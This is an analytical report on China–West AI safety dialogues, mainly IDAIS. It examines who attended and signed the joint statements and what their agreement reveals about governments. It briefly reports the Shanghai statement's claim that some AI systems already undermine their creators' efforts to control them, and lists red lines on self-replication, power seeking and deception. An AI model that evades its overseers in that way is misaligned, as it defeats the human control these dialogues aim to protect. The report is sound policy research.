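# Who takes part in AI safety dialogues between countries, and what their agreement shows about governments

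## What the dialogues are and what has to be judged

International dialogues on AI safety are meetings at which scientists, former officials and policy researchers from different countries discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. The meetings between China and the West attract the most attention, because China and the United States lead in building the most capable systems and their governments distrust each other. The harms discussed include AI helping terrorists make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and AI escaping the control of the people who run it. Since 2023, several of these meetings have ended in joint warnings, and a few in proposed limits on what anyone should let AI do.

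Critics think that when experts from two rival countries sign the same warning, it mostly shows what the experts believe, even though it sounds like agreement between the two countries. An official, funder or journalist who has to judge a meeting that produced such a warning needs to know what kind of meeting it was, what its organisers wanted and which part of the criticism applies to it.

### Official and unofficial talks

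Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. In September 2026, for example, Chinese and US teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues. China Daily called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Track II means unofficial talks between private experts, none of whom speaks for a government. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) explains that participants may still have close professional contacts in government, so long as everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity. The longest-running AI example is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began in October 2019. It has gone through twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40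 experts and funding from two private foundations, according to Yaqi Li's prize essay in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

Track 1.5 dialogues fall between the two. They are unofficial talks in which some serving officials take part, usually in a personal capacity. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) treats them as closely related to Track II. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with AI, trade and political trust on the agenda. The participants listed in MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) include Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and, on the American side, the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation. The label "Track 1.5" therefore doesn't guarantee that officials from both sides took part.

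Governments that distrust each other still have reasons to tolerate these dialogues. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in a podcast, Hass and Edelman's *From Geneva* (2026), that experts can look for places where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" and remain free to pick up an idea or walk away. He added that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies. Discretion also helps. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings commentary from April 2024, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote that both delegations had kept quiet partly so that the two governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Governments are also curious about their rivals. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported former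 officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Those former officials meant official talks, but Li makes much the same case for Track II, which he wants Congress to regard as a source of intelligence.

According to Guest and Williams, policymakers fear that participants in Track II meetings will spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, and that they will let slip how capable their own country's systems are. Guest and Williams therefore suggest safer topics, such as testing practices at AI companies. Their list includes serious subjects but leaves out comparisons of capability, which some arms control proposals would require. So whoever attends, agreement at a Track II meeting may come more easily partly because the hardest subjects are not discussed.

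Such meetings often produce a public consensus statement, which participants sign as individuals. One of the best known came from the March 2024 Beijing session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. It set out five red lines, meaning things the signatories say AI must never do or be able to do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) lists them as autonomous replication, power seeking, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception.

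No ministry has to respond to a text of this kind, and signing one does not bind the signatory's employer. Participants keep only what all of them can accept, so readers can see where views overlapped but not how much was left out. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), for example, names the members of both delegations, but the four days of discussion behind it were off the record, so outsiders cannot check what the participants argued about.

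### How many dialogues there are

Concordia AI, a Beijing-registered social enterprise that works on AI safety, keeps a database of unofficial AI dialogues between China and Western countries. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) counted eight since 2022. Only two dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the risks particular to them. The dialogues had also neglected biology, but in April 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, launched a forum on AI and biology, and INHR, which runs a separate AI dialogue series, added biology to its agenda. Concordia AI describes these as the first China–Western discussions of how AI affects biological security.

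By September 2026 the count had reached 12, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, who cited Concordia AI in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The same month, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities.

Kimmel does not list the 12 dialogues and calls them all "Track IIs", but Concordia AI's 2024 database counted Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues together. It covered Western countries in general, so a dialogue could qualify without any Americans, and it included AI dialogues on any subject. It also seems to have counted series rather than meetings, since IDAIS had already met twice by then and appears as one dialogue. If Concordia AI still uses those rules, as it probably does, the 12 are series of talks on AI in the broad sense, some with officials present, and the number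 devoted to frontier safety is smaller and unknown. The increase from eight to 12 is also a poor measure of growth, because the eight went back to 2022, while Kimmel gives the 12 when describing the two years since the governments' last AI safety dialogue.

According to the older database, participants across these dialogues in 2024 were mainly foreign policy and military experts, with few academic scientists or industry representatives. A "military expert" may be a retired officer or a professor, so this does not show that the armed forces took part. It is still relevant to the criticism, because the familiar picture of AI scientists talking among themselves fits only a minority of the dialogues, the ones about frontier safety, whose statements get the news coverage.

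### Three claims inside one criticism

Critics usually make three claims together: the participants already shared the same worries, they have little access to anyone who makes decisions, and their agreement therefore makes governments seem to agree more than they do. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim about prior agreement concerns participants' views before the meeting. An already-sympathetic participant is someone who, before being invited, had publicly stated the concern the dialogue is about. Some are to be expected, because good practice favours them. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who will engage constructively, for instance because they are "keen to work with others to improve AI safety". This is sensible advice for getting useful work done in a few days, but it makes the resulting agreement unsurprising to anyone who knew who was invited.

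The claim about access concerns how many steps separate a participant from someone who can decide what a state or company does. Li, who on the whole admires the dialogues, concedes that in Washington the researchers who attend Track II talks and the professionals who brief congressional committees work in largely separate worlds. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than their American counterparts, as they say Soviet participants did at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists. The claim can therefore be right about only one of the two delegations.

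Research into the participants cannot settle the claim about governments, because that claim depends on what the two governments want. Kimmel offers a small piece of evidence. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks on value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The exact ratings are not reliable, since there were only thirteen respondents, drawn from Kimmel's own contacts and some referrals, and former negotiators can be too pessimistic. Still, the difference between the groups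 is in the direction the critics would predict.

The three claims are not always true together. Some people are both sympathetic and close to power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the leading figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China in AI safety exchanges. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Other people could be unsympathetic and far from power, such as a seminar of junior academics, half of whom think that losing control of AI is science fiction. Agreement among them would be surprising, but no minister would hear about it.

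Participants can also have both faults and still describe the governments correctly. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. If a group of professors who had campaigned for that rule for years had signed a letter supporting it the same week, the letter would not have overstated the governments' agreement.

Even a text agreed directly between governments can claim more agreement than exists, and choosing ideal participants would not prevent this. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in 2015, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They were not sympathetic to each other on that subject, and they had the power to act on what they agreed. Yet Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, since neither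 side trusted the other to judge "intent".

Critics who prove the first two claims therefore remove a reason to believe that the governments agree, but they would have to look at policy to find evidence that the governments disagree.

### What a dialogue may be for

A narrow range of participants is a serious defect in some dialogues but hardly matters in others, depending on what each dialogue is meant to produce.

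Some dialogues aim at shared technical understanding. Brookings and Tsinghua, for instance, drew up a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. *The State of AI Safety in China* explains why this is needed. One Chinese term covers both AI "safety", which is protection against accidents and misuse, and AI "security", which is protection of the systems themselves from attack. According to analysis in China-US Focus, past expert exchanges have also clarified terminology, reviewed case studies and run simulations. People who share a worry can do all of this well, and may do it faster because they don't have to argue about whether the worry is justified. The risk is that they all share the same mistake. More of this work can also achieve only so much. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre, notes that experts have already discussed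 many of the technical questions, at IDAIS and elsewhere, and argues that the main obstacle is political.

Other dialogues aim at proposals. Edelman says that Track II can never have more access than the governments' own channel, but he hopes that it has better ideas. Some groundwork can be done without a meeting. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to find common ground. They would leave the testing of models for dangerous capabilities to governments and give Track II the newer and less settled approaches to safety. A like-minded group can write an excellent proposal but is badly placed to find out whether a defence ministry or an AI company would accept it, and Kimmel's poll suggests that the group may overestimate the chance.

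A third purpose is to build personal contacts. Sympathy does no harm here, but distance from government does, because a contact who can't reach anyone there is of little use in a crisis. Guest and colleagues urge organisers to make sure participants know the limits of each other's influence, so that trust survives when someone's employer acts against the views that person expressed. Distance can also shrink with time, so a guest list that looks weak one year may look better three years later. Li gives the example of Jade Leung, who went from an AI governance research centre at Oxford to become chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute, and took with her the relationships she had formed through cross-border research.

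The dialogues' value as a public signal suffers most. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers consider publishing a readout, so that everyone can see that experts in both countries are concerned about AI. They hope this will help to avert a situation in which each side neglects safety because it expects the other to do the same. Signatories who were already sympathetic are enough to show that some serious people in both countries are worried. But journalists tend to hear a larger message, that China and the West are coming together, and supporting it would take signatories who might well have refused to sign. Secrecy makes it harder to judge which message an agreement supports. Guest and colleagues also discuss withholding some or all of the participants' names, which lets people speak more freely but, they acknowledge, can reduce the dialogue's credibility.

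Anyone judging a particular meeting should therefore begin with the participants' names, because every later check depends on them. The next step is to look up what each participant had said in public before the invitation, and then how many steps separate each of them from a decision. Whether soldiers, intelligence officers and AI companies took part needs a separate check, since their absence can be easy to overlook in a list of eminent scientists. The statement should then be compared with what each government has done, before estimating how much the agreement proves. The dialogue's influence on governments is a separate question for later, because a dialogue that reveals little about governments today may still change what they do. The choice of guests for the next meeting comes last, since it depends on which checks the previous one failed.

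## Finding out who was in the room

Most dialogues leave some public record: a statement with names beneath it, a readout (the organisers' short account of the meeting) and often a group photograph on the website of a participant's university. None of these is a complete attendance list, so anyone checking who was there has to make one. A spreadsheet with one row per person is enough.

The first columns should record whether each name came from the statement, the readout or the photograph. These sources match less closely than one would expect. The organisers' own staff should be marked separately. They often sign, but an outsider learns almost nothing from their signatures, because they chose the guests and wanted a statement. The next columns should record the country where the person works, their employer, their present post and any former public office. Recording the country of work is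 safer than guessing a country from a surname. For example, Xin Chen and Yang-Hui He both signed the first IDAIS statement, but Chen worked in Zurich and He in London.

Many participants hold several posts. Using the same rule to pick one post for each person matters more than which rule is used, and the simplest is to take the first current post that the organisers list.

Former government posts take the most work to find, because organisers seldom list them. IDAIS gives no title for Fu Ying, the former vice minister of foreign affairs. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US Director of National Intelligence, led the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' American delegation to Beijing in October 2025. The committee listed him as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. Participant lists can also omit current roles. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*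 (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, names Andrew Yao among the leaders of CnAISDA. The IDAIS list for July 2025, five months after CnAISDA was founded, gives only his university and institute posts. It also omits Xue Lan's leadership role at CnAISDA.

The table should also have a column for rank. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes one AI governance session in 2026 at which Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the American remarks. Brookings calls this taking part "at the working level", but a row that read only "White House" would suggest more senior participation.

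Titles and affiliations also change after a meeting. The IDAIS site lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as a Nobel Prize winner among the signatories of the March 2024 statement, though he didn't win the prize until that October. The same list gives Johns Hopkins University as the affiliation of Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI governance, while the readout beside it gives the University of Toronto. Someone has evidently updated the entries, so a checker has to confirm what position each person held at the time of the meeting.

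### What the records leave out

Many dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was present. Others, like the one Blair attended, are entirely off the record. His delegation and its Chinese counterpart recommended that neither country carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. It would be useful to know whether Blair, a former intelligence chief, pressed for this, or whether the insurance executive in his delegation proposed it and Blair did not object.

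A list of signatories also leaves out people who attended but didn't sign. A statement with 24 signatures looks the same whether 24 people attended and all of them signed, or 40 attended and 16 withheld their names. People who declined the invitation are missing too, and some of them would be more informative than anyone who came, such as an official who thought the subject absurd or a company executive whose lawyers objected.

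Attendees who didn't sign a statement did not necessarily disagree with it. In its readout of the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, IDAIS named Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees, but he is not among the signatories. He may have disagreed with the text, found it awkward to sign because of his position, or left early. His laboratory helped to host the meeting, and he later joined the steering committee of a similar exercise in Singapore, so he is unlikely to object to the subject.

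People can also sign a statement without attending the meeting. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of IDAIS, signed the Shanghai statement, but the readout doesn't mention him, as it probably would have if he had attended. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement of September 2024. According to the readout, she joined on the second day, after the first day's discussions had supplied the basis of the text. Her signature shows that she supported the statement, but she probably didn't negotiate it.

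Organisers could fill most of these gaps without breaching confidentiality by publishing how many people they invited, how many came, how many they asked to sign and how many signed. Funders are well placed to ask for those numbers.

### Five meetings and what they asked for

IDAIS is a good case to practise on because it publishes names and its statements are well known. Its four founders are Bengio, of the Université de Montréal; Yao, of Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

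The Safe AI Forum, co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. At the time of the Venice meeting, it was still a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, according to FAR.AI's press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* adds that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. That removes one worry about how the Forum chooses its guests, but doesn't tell us who funds it.

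The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its statement called in general terms for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, to prevent uncontrolled development of frontier AI from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". The group was much more specific in Beijing in March 2024, when it proposed the red lines.

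In Venice that September, participants turned to institutions. They asked states for emergency preparedness agreements that would let authorities in different countries coordinate on AI risks, a framework of safety guarantees for advanced systems, and more money for research into ways to verify developers' and states' safety claims. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also lists independent audits among the requests. The entry marks the statement as "enacted" by a multinational initiative or organisation, so a researcher who filtered the database for enacted documents could easily mistake a letter from some thirty individuals for something states had adopted.

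The Shanghai statement of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Its signatories wrote that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted developers to face mandatory safety evaluations, with monitoring before and after release. They also called for global red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate the standards, and research into systems that are safe by design.

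The London meeting of 17–19 April 2026 was mainly about people misusing AI. The full text of its statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an article from the institute that Zhang founded. The signatories expected groups or individuals with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that crossed one would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. They wanted the agreement to be "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called for identity checks on users of the most dangerous cyber models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. They said the United States and China had a particular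 responsibility to coordinate these measures.

Over two and a half years, the requests moved from a general appeal to duties for particular parties. The emphasis also moved from AI escaping human control towards criminals and terrorists using it, though the London text still ends with a warning about loss of control. Both changes affect whose signatures are worth having. Professors of computer science are the right people to support a call for more safety research, but the signatories of a legal compact on release dates would ideally include a few people who set release dates or draft legal compacts.

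### Counting the signatories

An archived copy of the IDAIS site lists 19 signatories for Oxford, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. The table sorts signatories by the first current post listed beside each name and counts staff of the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI separately. The last two rows count people already counted in the rows above. The row for former officials includes only people whose past office IDAIS lists, plus Fu Ying.

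| | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 15 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Companies | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Government, government-affiliated and intergovernmental bodies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Other non-profit organisations | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Organisers' staff | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| No post printed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
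| Of these, based in China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Of these, former officials (minimum) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Without the organisers' staff, the four lists contain 93 signatures, and 64 of them, about seven in ten, come from universities and research institutes. (Many participants signed more than once, so there are fewer people than signatures.) The critics are therefore broadly right that IDAIS is scientists talking to scientists, though some rows need a closer look.

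Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, classes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as state-backed laboratories. Two of the Oxford signatories held posts at these laboratories, as did four in Beijing, six in Venice and five in Shanghai. Those posts don't make them officials, and some are quite junior researchers. But classing them only as academics would miss a connection to the state that most professors at Berkeley or Montreal don't have.

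Three of the six entries in the government row are from Singapore. Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI safety institute from a university, signed twice, and Ong Chen Hui of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, signed once. Karine Perset of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed in Oxford. The other two signed in Shanghai and work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which AI Safety in China calls a government-affiliated think tank. Nobody whose post was printed was a serving American official or worked directly for a Chinese ministry.

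The table undercounts former officials. Ed Felten, for instance, appears in the Oxford list as a Princeton professor, but he had been deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House. Biographies of the people listed without a post would probably add others.

All four company signatories in Beijing were Chinese. They were the chief executives of the AI companies Zhipu and RealAI, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the chairman of an investment firm. The only employee of an American frontier developer on any of the four lists is Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai.

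The Beijing list is weaker still as evidence about the United States. Eleven of its signatories worked outside China: three at American universities, three at Canadian ones (counting Hadfield, who was then at Toronto), two at Oxford, one in Singapore, and two on the organisers' staff. A journalist who wrote that Chinese and American experts had agreed on the red lines would be relying, on the American side, mainly on three professors from Berkeley and MIT.

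### Checking the lists against each other

Even well-kept lists contain mistakes. Tags on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* mark which statements each person signed, and they give totals of 20 for Oxford, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. The extra name for Oxford and Beijing is McGurk, the Safe AI Forum's co-founder, so the difference is unimportant. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Oxford statement with the same 19 names as the archived list.

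Venice matters slightly more because its two extra names are Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist. According to IDAIS's own readout, Zhang attended the meeting, and it would be odd for a founder to attend without signing, so 33 is probably the right total. That would bring the number of signatories from universities and research institutes up to 18. The tags don't help for Shanghai, since only Fu Ying has one.

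Other slips suggest that somebody typed the entries by hand. Perset's entry includes an MIT professorship that seems to belong to a neighbouring entry. The Chinese investor's entry contains an error message from a grammar-checking browser extension.

Dates and places also need checking. IDAIS dates the Oxford meeting to 31 October 2023, while ITU dates it to 18–20 October. The later date is probably when the statement came out. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* puts the meeting at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley Park. The names are easy to confuse, but governments, including those of China and the United States, held their own AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November, so the error makes a private meeting look like part of an official one. Noema made this mistake even though its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, so a writer with no connection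 to IDAIS could easily repeat it.

The table has no column for London. Tsinghua AIR printed the whole statement in two languages but left out the signatories. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published by Tsinghua IIIS, the institute that Yao heads, names only the four founders in its text. A starting point for finding the rest is the declaration's page on the IDAIS site, to which Tsinghua IIIS links. The group photograph can help establish who attended, though its caption identifies only the front row, made up of the same four founders. Until someone has coded the other names, it would be unwise to assume that London resembled Shanghai, particularly since London's subject was closer to the work of security agencies.

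### Meetings that no signatory list shows

The lists also leave out meetings that may have been the most useful part of two of these gatherings. According to IDAIS, the scientists in Beijing spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives. They presented the red lines, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. In Shanghai, the scientists again presented their finished text to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies.

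A critic who worked only from the lists would therefore underestimate the group's access to the Chinese government, though it is hard to tell by how much. IDAIS doesn't name the officials or their ministries, "senior" covers a wide range of ranks, and the only account of the officials' enthusiasm comes from the meeting's organisers. Officials are also usually polite to famous visitors. In the spreadsheet, these encounters belong in a separate column, marked as reported by the organisers, with the officials' names left blank.

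The access also seems to have been uneven. The scientists presented the Venice statement to a group of policymakers, but IDAIS didn't say which countries the policymakers came from, and it reports no session with American officials at any of the first four meetings. This is partly because two of the four took place in China and none in the United States.

### A trade dialogue and a conference in Singapore

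Other dialogues draw up their rosters differently. Blair's delegation went to Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations ran with the China-U.S. Green Fund. AI was one of several subjects, along with semiconductors and mobile networks. The published roster lists 16 Chinese members and eight Americans. Four of the Americans worked in investment, insurance or consulting, one worked for a technology trade association, two, including Blair, had university posts, and one was the president of the National Committee. The Chinese members were a mix of professors and people from electronics and semiconductor industry bodies. The National Committee described the participants as former officials and experts, but the roster doesn't identify the former officials.

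For IDAIS, we know who signed but have to work out who attended. Here, the list names the members of the two delegations, but no individual endorsements appear beneath the text.

This group was assembled to discuss trade and technology, yet it recommended that both countries promote AI red lines at the United Nations and set up a high-level dialogue on "loss of control". That is more surprising than the same advice from IDAIS, but it does not necessarily show that worry about uncontrollable AI has spread well beyond AI scientists. The Chinese delegation included two specialists in AI governance from Tsinghua, Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian, and MIRI quotes Xiao calling for US–China cooperation on AI's "existential risks" six months earlier. One or two such people can supply a paragraph that the rest have no reason to oppose. The delegates were also in effect recommending a meeting for other people,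 since they wanted leading laboratories and AI safety experts to conduct the new dialogue, and the American delegation had nobody from a frontier developer.

Singapore has gone furthest in bringing those people in. In April 2025 its government held a conference for AI scientists to draw up shared priorities for safety research, which were published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that participants came from 11 countries, including the United States and China, and that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the document, told Euronews that the Paris AI summit earlier that year had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to say "yes, there is an agreement". But the visible disagreement in Paris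 was between governments, when the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. The agreement in Singapore was about what scientists should study, so both could be real.

The second conference, on 18–19 May 2026, produced a longer document with many more contributors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 people from 13 countries. Some came from American companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and others from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes also contributed, as did the EU AI Office, an Indian ministry, CAICT and several parts of Singapore's government.

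No US government body appears on that roster, not even the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the American government. The closest connection is a former official, Elham Tabassi, who is listed under the Brookings Institution and was chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

The contributors come from a far broader range of employers than the people on any IDAIS list. The document gives employers but no job titles for most contributors, so someone listed under "OpenAI" or "Huawei" could be a junior researcher or a vice president. All of them contributed in an individual capacity. The group is not independent of IDAIS, since all four IDAIS founders sit on the 14-member steering committee.

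The documents also differ in what participants had to accept. Casper and Mindermann present theirs as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document", and argue that agreeing on where research should go, and sharing much of what it finds, serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". An employee of Alibaba or Anthropic can support better tests for dangerous capabilities without asking the employer to give anything up. The London statement, issued the month before, called for legally binding thresholds that could delay developers' products. If the same company employees had signed that statement, outsiders could have learned much more from the list of names about what the companies might accept.

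## Testing whether participants agreed before they met

Once the names are in a spreadsheet, two more columns help to show how much of the agreement existed before the meeting. The "prior commitment" column records whether each person had already signed a public warning about the same danger, and the "recurrence" column records whether they had signed at an earlier meeting in the same series. Both measures are imprecise. A signature shows what someone was willing to endorse in public, but a missing signature shows very little, since the person may have disagreed, been too busy or never heard of the letter.

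### Returning names

The quicker of the two checks is whether the same people keep signing. In the archived IDAIS lists, 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai in July 2025 had signed an earlier statement in the series. Six people signed all four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave. Heide runs the Safe AI Forum and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so as organisers they would be expected to attend each meeting. Excluding the organisers' staff, 17 of the 28 Shanghai signatories (61%) had signed before, and four people had signed all four statements, or five if Ya-Qin Zhang signed in Venice, as he probably did.

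The result hardly depends on who counts as an organiser. According to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Safe AI Forum began operating independently in the second half of 2024, so Gleave was arguably an ordinary guest in Shanghai. Including him gives 18 of 29, or 62%. Leaving him out, along with the five signatories who worked for the two Chinese institutes that helped host the meeting, gives 14 of 23, again 61%.

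The share of signatories who had signed before has grown each time, from 9 of 22 in Beijing to 14 of 26 in Venice and 17 of 28 in Shanghai. This is partly because the number of people who could return rose from 17 after Oxford to 42 by the summer of 2025. Most of those 42 did not sign in Shanghai. Over the four meetings, 53 people supplied the 93 signatures. Of those people, 29 signed once, while 12 signed three or four times and supplied 40 signatures between them. IDAIS therefore has a small permanent core and many people who come once or twice, so it is less closed than the 61% returning share in Shanghai suggests.

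The core is also more Western than the meetings as a whole. Of the 13 Shanghai signatories who worked outside China, ten had signed before, compared with seven of the 15 who worked in China. The eight Chinese newcomers, who included two people from CAICT and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, are better evidence of whether the concern is reaching new Chinese institutions than the famous names at the top of the list. London's returning share cannot be calculated without its full list of names.

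The same people also meet elsewhere. At least eight of the 14 members of the steering committee for Singapore's 2026 conference had signed an IDAIS statement. The digital edition of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who was new to IDAIS in Shanghai, as a contributor. In April 2026 Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, who had both signed in Shanghai, spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) describes the outcome as a joint warning by leading American and Chinese scholars. Treating the Shanghai statement, the Singapore document and the Capitol Hill warning as separate signs of convergence would mean counting some people three times.

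### Earlier warnings

Checking for prior commitment requires lists of people who had already warned about the dangers of AI. Four public appeals from 2023 to 2025 are the obvious sources, though their organisers asked for very different things.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published the "pause letter" in March 2023. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. At least three IDAIS signatories (Bengio, Russell and Tegmark) signed it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and neither did Hinton, who still worked for Google.

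Hinton left Google that May, and by the end of the month he had signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The statement is a single sentence: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. This time the three chief executives signed too: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did a research director at SenseTime and a research scientist at ByteDance, both Chinese companies. The statement contains no specific demands, which probably helps explain why people racing to build the technology felt able to sign it.

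The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released in September 2025, was more specific. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance non-profit) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* reports that they urged governments to set clear boundaries on how AI may be developed and used. More than 200 people backed the call at its launch, according to The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*. One example of a red line was that AI should never copy itself.

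The company employees who signed the call include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Anthropic's chief information security officer. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including more than a dozen from Google DeepMind. The three chief executives again did not sign, but Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), did. He is one of at least nine IDAIS signatories who also signed the call, not counting organisers' staff.

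Soon afterwards the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The Decoder linked the statement to the 2023 letter in its headline, *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. All four IDAIS founders signed, as did Hinton and Mary Robinson, who had signed in Venice. The other signatories were unusually mixed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names both Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the three companies did not sign this statement either.

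Senior company people sometimes sign specific statements too. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published a letter asking for a new approach to regulating the automation of AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If an organiser invites one of them to the next dialogue, the new industry participant may not be a sceptic.

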